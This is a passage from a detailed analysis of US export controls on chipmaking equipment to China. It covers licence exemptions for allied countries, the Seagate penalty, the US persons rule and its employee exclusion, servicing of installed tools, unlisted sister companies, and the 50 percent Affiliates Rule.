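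The rules still don't cover some foreign-made goods. A seller can ship a general-purpose valve to SMIC without a US licence if the valve is made in Malaysia with no American parts or technology and fits none of the listed equipment classes. The maker of an identical valve in Ohio would need a licence. An ordinary foreign-made etching tool can also go to an unlisted fab that makes only older chips. BIS deliberately left such tool sales unrestricted because it was trying to hinder advanced production without disrupting the rest of the industry.

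Patel and colleagues identified another weakness that a wider rule cannot easily fix. A supplier can deliver tools to a warehouse in China, and someone can later move them into any fab. BIS says that moving a tool from the warehouse to the fab that was its intended end user at the time of export is not an in-country transfer. Moving it to a different fab would be an in-country transfer and could need a licence. The distinction is clear enough, but an outsider may have trouble proving which fab the parties originally intended.

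BIS also created a licence exception for some listed fabs that are not making advanced chips. Suppliers can send them older equipment if they notify BIS 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days and confirm each year that nobody is using the equipment to make advanced chips. Only one listed company was eligible at the start.

Another provision added since November 2024 lets BIS tell a company individually that foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under section 734.9 and need a licence. This could help address the complaint that letters about Hua Hong would achieve little unless they covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a letter can cover items that fail the published tests or only confirm that items pass them.

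### Which countries are exempt?

BIS's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024) lists 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Hamamoto still counted 33 in October 2026.

Under the equipment version, an exporter in one of the 33 countries needs no licence unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS gives the same exemption to exporters in any other country that has adopted equivalent controls on the tools.

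The footnote 5 exemption depends on both where the tool is shipped from and where the seller is headquartered. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* sets out the conditions as of December 2024. They are looser for South Korea than for Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia because South Korea belongs to Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners. A seller shipping from South Korea needs a licence only for tools in ECCN 3B993, which BIS introduced in December 2024 for some tools used to make advanced chips, and only if South Korea has no equivalent controls on them.

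The table assumes that the foreign-made tool is subject to the EAR only because of the December 2024 rules.

| Seller and place of shipment | High-end tool in the equipment version, to any fab in China | Other covered tool, to a footnote 5 fab |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No licence | No licence |
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | No licence | No licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence only for 3B993 tools that South Korea does not control equivalently |
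| Taiwanese, Singaporean or Malaysian company, from home | Licence, unless the home country has equivalent controls | Licence |
| American company's subsidiary, from Singapore or Malaysia | Licence, unless the shipping country has equivalent controls | Licence |
| Japanese or Dutch company's subsidiary, from Singapore or Malaysia | Licence, unless the shipping country has equivalent controls | Licence only for 3B993 tools |

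The rules are less clear for an American company that ships a foreign-made tool from, say, Germany. The equipment version exempts the company. The December 2024 conditions for footnote 5 did not appear to require a licence either, since they singled out only Chinese-owned exporters in the 33 countries. Hamamoto, working from the October 2026 text, describes the footnote 5 exemption more narrowly, as covering companies that both ship from an exempt country and are headquartered in one. An American company would be unwise to rely on the wider reading without asking BIS.

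The exemptions leave control of Japanese and Dutch tools largely to the Japanese and Dutch governments. Both have broadly matched the American restrictions that cover all of China, according to Patel and colleagues, but as of October 2024 they had not matched the Entity List or the controls on particular end uses. If a Japanese tool is not on Japan's control list, its maker may therefore be able to ship it from Japan to a footnote 5 fab, while an American competitor in Malaysia needs a licence to ship a similar tool there.

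Exempt suppliers are still subject to the Huawei version, which applies equally to shipments from Japan and Malaysia. They are also still subject to the ordinary 25 percent rule and the controls on American spare parts.

BIS justified the exemptions by noting that these governments belong to multilateral export-control groups and have the authority to control the important tools themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea belongs to the same groups but isn't exempt. The exemptions cover the home countries of ASML and Tokyo Electron, the largest foreign toolmakers, which fits a diplomatic bargain at least as well as a legal principle.

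### The Seagate penalty

The leading penalty under the foreign direct product rule was for sales of hard disk drives, not chipmaking tools. In April 2023 Seagate, a drive maker run from California, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS had widened the version of the rule that covers Huawei in August 2020. Over the next 13 months, Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion.

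Only two other companies could have supplied the drives, and both publicly announced that they had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate kept selling, became Huawei's only supplier and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with it. Hamamoto uses the case to illustrate that the Huawei version of the rule applies to any item that meets its production test, even goods like hard drives that are not especially sensitive.

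The dispute was about how much of the manufacturing process that test covered. Seagate, which made drives in several countries, believed it needed to consider only the last stage. BIS held that the whole process counted, including work on components and testing. Seagate's factories used equipment derived from listed US technology, so the drives were subject to the EAR. Seagate said it had believed at the time that the sales were lawful.

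BIS's reading of the rule matters to chipmakers and toolmakers because their products go through many more production stages than a hard drive does. Under that reading, a company that audits only its final assembly line has not applied the rule properly. Applied Materials made a similar mistake when it treated late-stage work in South Korea as determining the origin of its implanters.

Seagate's penalty is still larger than Applied's, but it was only about 27 percent of the value of the sales, compared with 200 percent for Applied. BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its net profit from the drives. BIS let the company pay in instalments over five years, required audits, and suspended a five-year denial of export privileges.

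Seagate settled, so no judge decided whether BIS had read the production test correctly. The case also did not show how BIS would enforce the rule against a company with no American business, because Seagate had offices, customers and staff in the United States and could not have ignored a denial of export privileges.

### The argument over American reach

BIS says explicitly that the Entity List versions bind companies outside the United States. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the government to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", by both American and foreign persons. BIS argues that the Act's purposes include restricting products of American technology and software that could be used to undermine US security. BIS considers China's effort to build its own advanced chip industry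 a threat of this kind.

Congress plainly expected the Act to reach foreigners, so the argument is strong on whom the Act covers. It is weaker on which items the Act covers, because the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" leaves open whether that jurisdiction extends to a Malaysian machine with a Taiwanese chip inside. BIS answered that question in its own regulations. A foreign company would find that answer hard to challenge in an American court, because Congress exempted BIS's export-control work from the statute that companies normally use to contest federal rules.

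The rule is harder to justify under international law. States generally accept that a government may regulate conduct on its territory and by its own nationals, but a Malaysian company's sale to a Chinese fab fits neither category. The European Community raised this objection in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a government cannot use them to claim authority over whoever holds them abroad. President Reagan lifted the restrictions within months, without conceding the legal point.

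The United States replies that a country may set conditions on its technology, and that companies benefiting from it have to accept them. This is persuasive when a licensee builds a machine from American blueprints, but less so when the only American connection is a common chip that a Taiwanese fab made on an American machine, perhaps one bought years before the rule existed.

BIS defends even this distant connection by arguing that modern tools need chips, and that the chips "could not have been produced" without US technology. But the production test does not require proof that US technology was necessary. The test is met if the fab used relevant equipment, even if a Japanese machine with no American technology could have done the same job.

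Allied governments also had practical objections. Five weeks before the new rules, Patel and colleagues warned that a zero threshold would do serious diplomatic damage, especially in the Netherlands, which regards ASML as one of its most important companies. They supported it anyway, reasoning that it would stop Tokyo Electron and other foreign competitors from taking the sales that American companies lost, because every tool Tokyo Electron ships uses some American component, software or intellectual property.

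BIS adopted the zero threshold but exempted the countries where it would have had this effect. The exemptions avoided a dispute with Washington's closest partners but gave up much of the benefit that Patel and colleagues expected. BIS made a small concession to companies still bound by the rules. It reviews a footnote 5 licence application case by case if a foreign-made item not subject to the licence requirement performs the same function, unless the customer's Entity List entry sets a different review policy.

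Another risk is that foreign toolmakers will respond by removing American content from their products. Patel and colleagues consider this practically impossible even in the medium term, citing the Windows operating system as an example of something hard to replace. The newer versions of the rule make it harder still, because a toolmaker would also need chips from factories that use no relevant equipment. Over a longer period, though, the rule gives every non-exempt toolmaker a reason to look for such chips and Chinese suppliers a reason to offer them.

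China regards the rule as an abuse of export controls and an interference in trade between other countries. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS released the new versions, China's commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are metals used in chips and military equipment. The ministry said that anyone, in any country, who passed Chinese-origin supplies of these metals to American users would also be legally responsible.

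In October 2025 China went further and announced controls on some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended these controls the following month during a truce with the United States. Copying the American method weakened China's claim that the method is illegitimate, but it also gave other governments a concrete reason to worry about the precedent. If the Chinese controls had taken effect, a Malaysian toolmaker whose machine contained a chip covered by US rules and a magnet covered by Chinese rules could have needed a US licence to ship it to China and a Chinese licence to ship it elsewhere.

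## What may Americans not do for a Chinese fab?

Under the US persons rule, Americans and American companies need a licence from BIS to supply or service certain foreign-made equipment in China. Toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese fabs within days of BIS introducing the rule in October 2022. A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies from the US or allied countries, so the rule now applies to far fewer people.

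### Who counts as a US person?

For this rule, BIS's *Definitions of Terms* puts three groups under the heading:

- US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, wherever they live
- companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches
- anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality

A Dutch engineer is therefore a US person while working in Arizona, but not after flying home. An American company's foreign branch counts because it is legally part of the company. A foreign subsidiary is normally a separate company under foreign law, so it doesn't count. Applied Materials Korea is probably not a US person, but its parent and any Americans on its staff are.

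BIS can regulate people as well as goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act directs the President to control US persons' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, among other things, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). Chipmaking is not on that list, so BIS used the weapons controls to cover it. It issued what is in effect an is-informed letter to all US persons, notifying them that certain work for Chinese fabs "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction and therefore needs a licence.

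The link to weapons is loose, since most advanced chips go into ordinary phones and computers. One commenter wrote to BIS that no ally had told its citizens that supporting advanced chipmaking in China could by itself support such weapons. In its 2023 reply, BIS explained how it had narrowed the US rule and did not dispute the claim about allies.

### Which work needs a licence?

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text of section 744.6, sets out three grounds. All of them concern items that are not subject to the EAR. "Chinese-owned" in the table means that the company running the facility, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

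| Item outside the EAR | Destination | What the US person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Any item | A Chinese-owned facility that makes advanced-node chips | That someone will use the item to develop or make chips at such a facility |
| Equipment, materials, software or technology matching an entry in the electronics category of the Commerce Control List | A Chinese-owned chip facility | That someone will use the item to develop or make chips there; the licence requirement applies if the US person does not know whether the facility makes advanced chips |
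| Specified high-end tools, with some related software and technology | Anywhere in China | That the item is of this kind and is going to China; the customer and the use do not matter |

"Know" again includes awareness of a high probability. Suppose an American sales manager arranges to send a foreign-made general-purpose valve to a Shanghai fab. The manager needs a licence if they know the fab makes advanced chips, but not if they have honestly failed to find out. If the item is a foreign-made etching machine that matches 3B991, the manager needs a licence even if they have honestly failed to find out, because the second ground applies. BIS expects US persons to check public information, market data, the item's capability and the customer's end-use statements. They can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular fab.

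The definition of an advanced chip is the same as in section 744.23. For working memory, BIS has replaced the 18-nanometre test it used in 2023 with limits on memory cell area, memory density and the number of vertical connections through the chip. BIS's summary of its November 2026 chip rule mentions no change to the US persons rule.

Without a licence, a US person may not authorise a covered shipment, carry out its delivery, or service the item, which includes installing, maintaining and repairing it. An executive in California who approves a sale from a foreign warehouse has authorised it, even if the goods never enter the United States. The rule does not cover an assistant who then books the freight, because BIS excludes clerical work and carrying out someone else's decision. Under BIS's first guidance, as reproduced in National Law Review, this exclusion did not apply if there was evidence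 that the assistant knew of a violation.

This list is much shorter than the one for weapons programmes and military intelligence, where "support" includes financing, negotiating and any employment that the US person knows may help. An American who advises a fab on recruitment is probably outside the chip controls, because the advice does not directly relate to supplying or servicing a specific item.

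There is also an exemption from the third ground for service work at a fab that makes only older chips. An American working for a Malaysian toolmaker could repair a high-end tool at such a fab without a licence, but would need one to deliver the same tool there. The wording is harder to apply to an advanced fab in China owned by a South Korean company. The exemption excludes that fab because it makes advanced chips, but refers to the first ground, which covers only Chinese-owned fabs.

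As with the advanced-fab requirements in section 744.23, no licence exceptions are available and BIS usually presumes denial for Chinese companies. But it decides case by case if something not covered by the licence requirement could do the same job.

This section leaves out American machines because other parts of the EAR already cover them. Section 744.23 does not restrict labour as such, but an engineer can do little for an advanced fab without spare parts, software or technology, and these need licences if they are subject to the EAR. BIS defines technology to include spoken information necessary to maintain or repair a machine, so even explaining a repair can be an export. Whenever BIS widens the foreign direct product rule, some foreign tools become subject to the EAR and are therefore no longer covered by the US persons rule.

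### The withdrawals of October 2022

BIS released the original rule on 7 October 2022 and did not exempt people working at American or allied companies. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled employees out of China's top memory chipmaker that month, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). *Tech war*, by Pan, Cao and Qu, reported that ASML and Lam were withdrawing American engineers from Chinese operations.

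In an email that soon leaked, ASML's American managers told their staff not to service, ship to or support "any customers in China until further notice", according to EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers; TSMC Gets One-Year Waiver*. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* reports that the order covered US citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. These categories closely follow BIS's definition of an individual US person. An ASML spokeswoman told Koc (2022) that the email was genuine and that the company was taking precautions while it assessed the rule.

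The order was broader than the law, which did not cover every fab in China. But it applied only to employees in the United States, and ASML had many employees elsewhere. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company could keep shipping less sophisticated tools to China from Europe. ASML expected the total indirect effect of the American measures to be about 5 percent of its order backlog. Applied Materials expected to lose roughly $400 million of sales in a single quarter, Whalen reports in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*.

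These figures measure different things, and neither isolates the effect of withdrawing people. BIS introduced the controls on items for advanced fabs at the same time as the US persons rule, so Lam's engineers would have been short of parts even if they could have stayed. ASML is the better test of the rule because it could supply many of its machines from Europe. The rule disrupted the work of ASML's American staff, but the company could still use other people.

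The withdrawals still hurt fabs, which run around the clock and lose production whenever a machine stops. They may also have deprived the US government of information. When a commenter worried that Chinese fabs would resell equipment to military manufacturers, BIS replied in 2023 that toolmakers typically have staff on site, but the rule had removed some of those staff from the fabs that worried BIS most.

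### The exclusion for employees

BIS revised the rule with effect from 17 November 2023. It said it wanted to avoid unduly undermining the ability of US persons to work for companies from the United States and close allies. Under the current text, the three grounds do not apply to an individual US person who works for, or on behalf of, a company that meets two conditions:

1. The company's headquarters are in the US or in one of the countries that BIS places in Country Groups A:5 and A:6.
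2. An entity headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo does not own a majority of it.

Country Group A:5 includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A:6, a second group of partners, includes Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. An American working for a Singaporean company can deliver its etching machine to an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, but one working for a Malaysian company may still need a licence because Malaysia is in neither group. An American who works directly for a Chinese fab is not exempt either.

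The ownership condition requires a majority owner, so a Dutch company that is exactly half Chinese-owned does not meet it. The suspended Affiliates Rule is stricter and would apply at 50 percent. The condition also refers to majority ownership by "an entity", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a company in which two unrelated Chinese shareholders hold 30 percent each.

Freelancers have to apply the test to each job, because work on behalf of a Japanese toolmaker can be exempt while the same work for a Malaysian one needs a licence.

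The exclusion protects only individuals. An American company remains a US person and still needs a licence to authorise, deliver or service covered foreign items, even if none of its employees needs one personally. For example, if Lam's headquarters approves a sale by its Malaysian subsidiary, Lam itself has authorised the shipment. It is less clear whether Lam has done so if managers in Malaysia decide alone, and the text does not specify how independent they would have to be.

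It also complicates SemiAnalysis's 2024 claim that such sales were lawful as long as no US persons took part. By then, the nationality of a toolmaker's engineers mattered much less than which company had approved the sale. Allied toolmakers have a similar problem if they employ their American staff through a US subsidiary. The exemption covers the staff but not the subsidiary, because it is organised under US law.

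### One machine, three service visits

Suppose an unlisted, Chinese-owned fab in Shanghai bought a Dutch cleaning machine in 2021. The machine is not subject to the EAR, though it matches 3B991's description of ordinary chipmaking equipment. It now has a leak, and the fab is considering three ways to get it repaired.

A Chinese fab could call a maintenance company from Texas, which would send an American engineer with foreign-made parts and no controlled American technology. The engineer is personally exempt from the licence requirement, but the company needs a licence to service a foreign item at the fab if it knows that the fab makes advanced chips.

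Second, the Dutch manufacturer could send an American engineer from its own staff in the Netherlands to do the same work with the same parts. This visit needs no US licence because the manufacturer is not a US person and has no Chinese majority owner.

Third, the manufacturer could send a Dutch engineer with a replacement seal made in Ohio and classified as EAR99. US controls do not cover the engineer's labour, but taking the American seal from the Netherlands to Shanghai is a reexport. Section 744.23 requires a licence for it if the manufacturer knows that the fab makes advanced chips. The seal's low price does not exempt it, because it is a separate spare part.

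| Visit | The visitor's company knows the fab makes advanced chips | It does not know what the fab makes | It knows the fab makes only older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American engineer, American company | Company needs a licence | Company needs a licence | No licence |
| American engineer, Dutch company | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Dutch engineer with American seal | Licence for the seal | No licence | No licence |

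If the fab were on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR, the seal would need a licence in every column. The other two rows would stay the same, because a listing restricts items subject to the EAR and these visitors bring none.

The Dutch company can avoid the remaining US requirement by sending its engineer with a seal that is also outside the EAR. The visit then involves nothing American, so only Dutch law could prohibit it.

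### What Dutch and Japanese engineers can still do

The best public evidence that allied companies kept servicing machines in China is that the US tried to stop them. Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the US government was pressing the Netherlands to end servicing of some machines already there. ASML had never been able to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it had sold many older deep ultraviolet machines, and controls on new sales do little about those already installed. Some analysts suspected that one of these older machines had made the relatively advanced processor in a 2023 Huawei phone.

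The Dutch government appears to control at least some servicing case by case. TweakTown, citing Reuters, reported that the government did not want a blanket decision but would probably approve servicing for Chinese customers more slowly and refuse it more readily.

Servicing was still going on in November 2026, when Dutch ministers were fighting the MATCH Act, an American bill that would end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act as Chip-Tool Servicing Curbs*. The bill would have little effect on this work if the Netherlands had already stopped it. ASML's local Chinese employees, rather than Dutch nationals, may well do much of the repair work. The difference hardly matters for the US persons rule, since neither group is American, apart from any individuals who happen to be.

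There is less evidence about Japanese engineers. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The threat implies that Japanese companies were still doing such work, but it doesn't show which fabs they served.

The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing rules for chipmaking equipment, which took effect in 2023. The rules cover goods, software and technology, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer may need permission from their government to bring a controlled part or share controlled know-how. Neither country appears to restrict its citizens' work as the US does, or to have banned servicing outright. It is less clear how much routine repair work either government licenses in 2026.

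The gap probably helps a fab most with its Dutch and Japanese machines. A Dutch engineer who knows ASML's tools cannot easily take over a Lam etching machine, which needs Lam's parts and software. American toolmakers therefore have a fair complaint that the rules hold back their service business while foreign competitors repair other machines in the same fab.

The MATCH Act would deal with this by giving the allies 150 days to align their controls or face American controls on their tools, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), the Dutch government called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners,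 and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

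## How could unlisted sister companies buy what listed ones could not?

A sister company that BIS has not listed may be able to buy new American machines directly from the manufacturer, because the Entity List identifies companies by name and anyone can register a company under a new name. A listed fab that already has the same kinds of machines may depend on foreign engineers and foreign parts to keep them running.

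BIS tried to deal with this through the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, but suspended the rule six weeks later, after trade talks with China. As of December 2026, the older, looser standard still applies.

### Separate companies, separate customers

BIS calls the older approach the "legally distinct" standard. A listing covers the named company and any branch or operating division that is not a separate legal entity, even if the branch trades under another name. It does not by itself cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, parent or sister company. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the agency updated on the day of the suspension, confirm this.

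A new company registered by a listed fab is unlisted, even if the fab owns all its shares and appoints the same directors. BIS can add it to the list, but only after learning that it exists and persuading a majority of the interagency committee that it poses a risk. In the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which contains the Affiliates Rule, BIS complained that it had often published extra rules to list such companies and that their owners could always create more.

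The standard was looser still outside China. BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Before the Affiliates Rule, the listing did not cover the office unless BIS had listed the office separately or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the company in China. The FAQs are stricter. They treat every branch as part of the listed company and state no exception for branches in other countries, so a careful seller would follow them.

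An unlisted company avoids the Entity List requirement but is still subject to the controls on high-end tools and advanced fabs. An unlisted sister company is therefore most useful for buying 3B991 tools and EAR99 parts, if it appears to make only older chips. Many 3B991 tools work equally well on advanced production lines.

### When the listed company is the real buyer

Suppose a fab called West is on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR. Its unlisted sister company, East, makes only older chips, and a manufacturer in Ohio knows this. East wants a 3B991 etching machine.

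| What happens | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| East buys the machine and uses it for its own chips | No |
| West places the order and has the machine shipped to East | Yes, because a listed company is the purchaser |
| East places the order on West's behalf and passes the machine on | Yes, because West is the real end user |
| East uses the machine for a year, then decides to sell it to West | Not for the first sale, but East needs one for the transfer |
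| East keeps the machine but uses it on West's wafers | Possibly, because the end use or end user may have changed |

The first sale is lawful even if the manufacturer knows that West and East have the same owner, but the third sale is not. BIS warns that a company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one is probably breaking the law. Such a company may be causing or aiding a violation, or breaching General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in an item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. That prohibition also applies to a front with no corporate tie to the listed company.

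To the seller in Ohio, the first and third sales can look identical. BIS therefore encourages anyone selling to an affiliate of a listed company to check that the affiliate is a separate legal entity and that the goods will not end up with the listed company. BIS treats a shared address as a red flag. The seller must then verify that the customer is not the listed company under another name and does not intend to pass the goods to it.

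### The fabs linked to Huawei

The best-known allegations about sister companies concern Huawei, which is itself listed. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about what they called "Huawei's clandestine chip network" and asked her to act against three unlisted chipmakers, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn. BIS had listed a fourth company, PXW, in 2022. In its 2025 report, the committee also named the toolmaker SiCarrier.

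| Company | Business | Alleged basis for the link to Huawei | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | Advanced processors | BIS saw a risk of diversion to a listed party; the committee calls it a major Huawei fab | December 2022 |
| Pengxinxu (also PST) | Chipmaking | Same state owner as PXW; Chinese media group it with PXW and SwaySure | December 2024 |
| SwaySure | Memory chips | Same state owner; former Huawei executives run it; reports of joint research | December 2024 |
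| Qingdao SiEn | Chipmaking | Press reports; Huawei held at least serious talks about investing | December 2024 |
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking equipment | Same state owner; the committee says Huawei heavily supports it | December 2024 |

PXW, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiCarrier are sister companies because they share an owner, an investment company that belongs to the Shenzhen city government. That doesn't make them subsidiaries of Huawei. The city might well have its own reasons for owning several chip companies, such as wanting a chip industry.

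The rest of the evidence varies in quality. The presence of former Huawei executives at SwaySure is a meaningful connection. The claim that SwaySure and Huawei did research together is weaker, because the letter's footnotes for it cite discussion and question-and-answer pages on Baidu, a Chinese internet service. The letter also relies on Bloomberg's reporting, including a 2023 article about a trade group's warning that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs. For SiEn, the letter offers little evidence beyond such reports.

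Neither the letter nor the 2025 report includes a reply from any of the five companies, so the case against them is one-sided as well as partly second-hand.

BIS evidently found the concern credible. Less than seven weeks after the letter, it added 140 entities to the list, including the three chipmakers. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that SwaySure, PXW and some SMIC affiliates also received footnote 5, which brings wider controls on foreign-made tools. But BIS can list a company because of what it might do, so a listing doesn't prove that the company passed equipment to Huawei.

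PXW's sister companies remained unlisted for two years after PXW was listed. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that the wider Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27 percent from 2023. It had spent almost nothing in 2022. The 2024 total would have made the network the world's fourth-largest buyer, with more than half of the equipment coming from American companies.

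The $7.3 billion figure is an estimate, and much of it depends on which companies belong to the network. SemiAnalysis counted companies that it believed Huawei controlled, including some in which Huawei's role was disputed or hard to document. It called the purchases sanctions evasion but acknowledged that the unlisted companies were free to import advanced equipment. Most of the spending could have been lawful, even if every company in the network was working for Huawei.

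### Two buildings and a bridge

An unlisted company's fab can be physically connected to a listed one. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One building was on the Entity List and worked on advanced processors. The other was unlisted, officially ran only older processes and could import tools that its neighbour could not.

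Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and only some of them need the most advanced machines. A fab could send a wafer across a bridge to the unlisted building next door for an etching step, then bring it back for the next one. The etching machine would stay in the unlisted building, so an inspector would find it where the paperwork said it was.

The last case in the table above is legally awkward because the wafer moves instead of the tool. Using a tool on a listed fab's advanced wafers could count as an in-country transfer, and so violate the EAR, even if the tool stays where it is. A manufacturer that knew of such a plan before shipping the tool would also need a licence. But proving the violation would probably require production records from inside the fab.

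Patel and colleagues offer no such records. They reasonably imply that something crosses the bridge, since few companies would build an automated track and leave it idle. But SMIC could also use the track to move wafers for older chips. The bridge shows that sharing would be easy, but not how much of it happened.

Their other example is Pengjin, an unlisted start-up working on gallium nitride chips, which was building a fab across the street from PXW, with no bridge between them. It could import nearly all the Western equipment that PXW was barred from buying without a licence, including tools critical to 7-nanometre chips. Proximity alone is weaker evidence than a bridge, since chip companies often cluster together, but it would make a later transfer cheap and hard to notice.

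### The spin-off of AMIES

A listed company can also move part of its business into a new company. BIS listed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading maker of lithography machines, in 2022. In February 2025 a lithography company called AMIES appeared in Shanghai. According to Kharon, SMEE has since transferred full or shared rights in several thousand patents to AMIES. An AMIES employee told Chinese media that the company's core staff and technology came from SMEE's group.

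AMIES and SMEE share two direct minority shareholders, several state-owned parents further up the ownership chain, and some board members, but AMIES is not a subsidiary of SMEE. Starting in December 2025, SMEE sold its entire stakes in two unlisted subsidiaries, a metals processor and an investment company, to AMIES.

Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Kharon that the spin-off could well have legitimate business motives. SMEE's business had appeared to stall, and the AMIES employee described the new company as focused on equipment it could bring to market quickly. But Feldgoise said that, whatever the intention, SMEE had created a company that could buy US-origin items more easily than SMEE could.

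Being unlisted helps a toolmaker less than it helps a fab, because section 744.23 also restricts supplies to unlisted Chinese toolmakers. AMIES probably gains most from access to EAR99 parts, which that restriction doesn't cover. A supplier can sell it an ordinary American bearing without a licence, as long as the bearing isn't ultimately for SMEE or another restricted user.

Some of AMIES's customers are also listed. Chinese media reported that its 500th lithography machine would go to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company that BIS listed in 2020. If that machine is subject to the EAR, for instance because it contains enough controlled American parts, AMIES would need a licence to deliver it.

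### Did Lam move its sales to substitute companies?

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Lam Research's revenue from Chinese companies under US restrictions at the time of sale fell by about $900 million between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its revenue from all the companies restricted by February 2025, including those not yet restricted at the time of sale, rose by $2 billion. The committee concluded that Lam "may have" redirected sales to new companies that filled the same role as the restricted ones.

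The shift looks even larger after separating the two groups. Companies restricted at the time of sale fell from 29 to 7 percent of Lam's revenue in China, while the larger group, which includes them, rose from 39 to 59 percent. Customers that the government restricted only later therefore grew from about 10 percent of Lam's Chinese revenue to about 52 percent. (This assumes that no company came off the lists in the meantime.)

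The committee said that it had not looked for illegal activity and that its finding did not imply that Lam had broken any law. It also used "restricted" to include companies on Pentagon and Treasury lists that don't create an export licence requirement. Before December 2024, Lam generally needed no Entity List licence to sell to companies such as SwaySure.

The figures show where the sales went but not why. Lam may have looked for new customers to replace the old ones, or unlisted fabs may have rushed to order before BIS restricted them too. Patel and colleagues believe such stockpiling drove much of the growth in sales to China.

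They also quote Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, who said a Chinese flash-memory customer, perhaps Lam's largest, had disappeared in 2023 after new restrictions. He said the growth that followed was "a different mix entirely", with almost no flash-memory business from domestic Chinese companies. If so, many of the new customers were not making the same product as the main customer Lam had lost, which weakens the committee's claim that they filled the same role. They could still have been serving the same national effort, or secretly serving the same company.

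### The 50 percent test

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that it was closing "a significant loophole". BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury Department, which had long used it for financial sanctions.

Under the rule, a foreign company is subject to Entity List restrictions if one or more listed companies own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. BIS adds up the listed owners' stakes, even if the owners are unrelated. The company is then subject to the strictest restrictions that apply to any of those owners.

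Suppose West, the listed fab from the earlier example, needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR. Delta, a listed toolmaker, needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List. West buys 30 percent of a new chipmaker called Newfab, and Delta buys 20 percent:

30 percent + 20 percent = 50 percent

The rule covers Newfab, and West's stricter terms apply to it, so even an EAR99 bolt needs a licence. The result would be the same if West held 20 percent and Delta held 30.

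Newfab then buys 50 percent of a parts supplier. The rule covers the supplier too, because Newfab is now restricted itself and its entire 50 percent stake counts. The rule doesn't multiply the stakes, which would put West and Delta's indirect ownership at only 25 percent.

Small changes to Newfab's ownership can have large effects.

| Owners of Newfab | Listed owners' total | Does the rule cover Newfab? |
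|---|---|---|
| West 30 percent, Delta 20, unlisted investors 50 | 50 percent | Yes |
| West 29 percent, Delta 20, unlisted investors 51 | 49 percent | No |
| West 29 percent, Delta 20, Huawei 1, unlisted investors 50 | 50 percent | Yes |
| West 49 percent and control of the board, an unlisted partner 51 | 49 percent | No |
| An unlisted state investor 100 percent, which also owns all of West | 0 percent | No |

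In the third case, Huawei's 1 percent completes the total and can also subject the company to the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, points out that even a negligible Huawei stake can have this effect once a company reaches the threshold.

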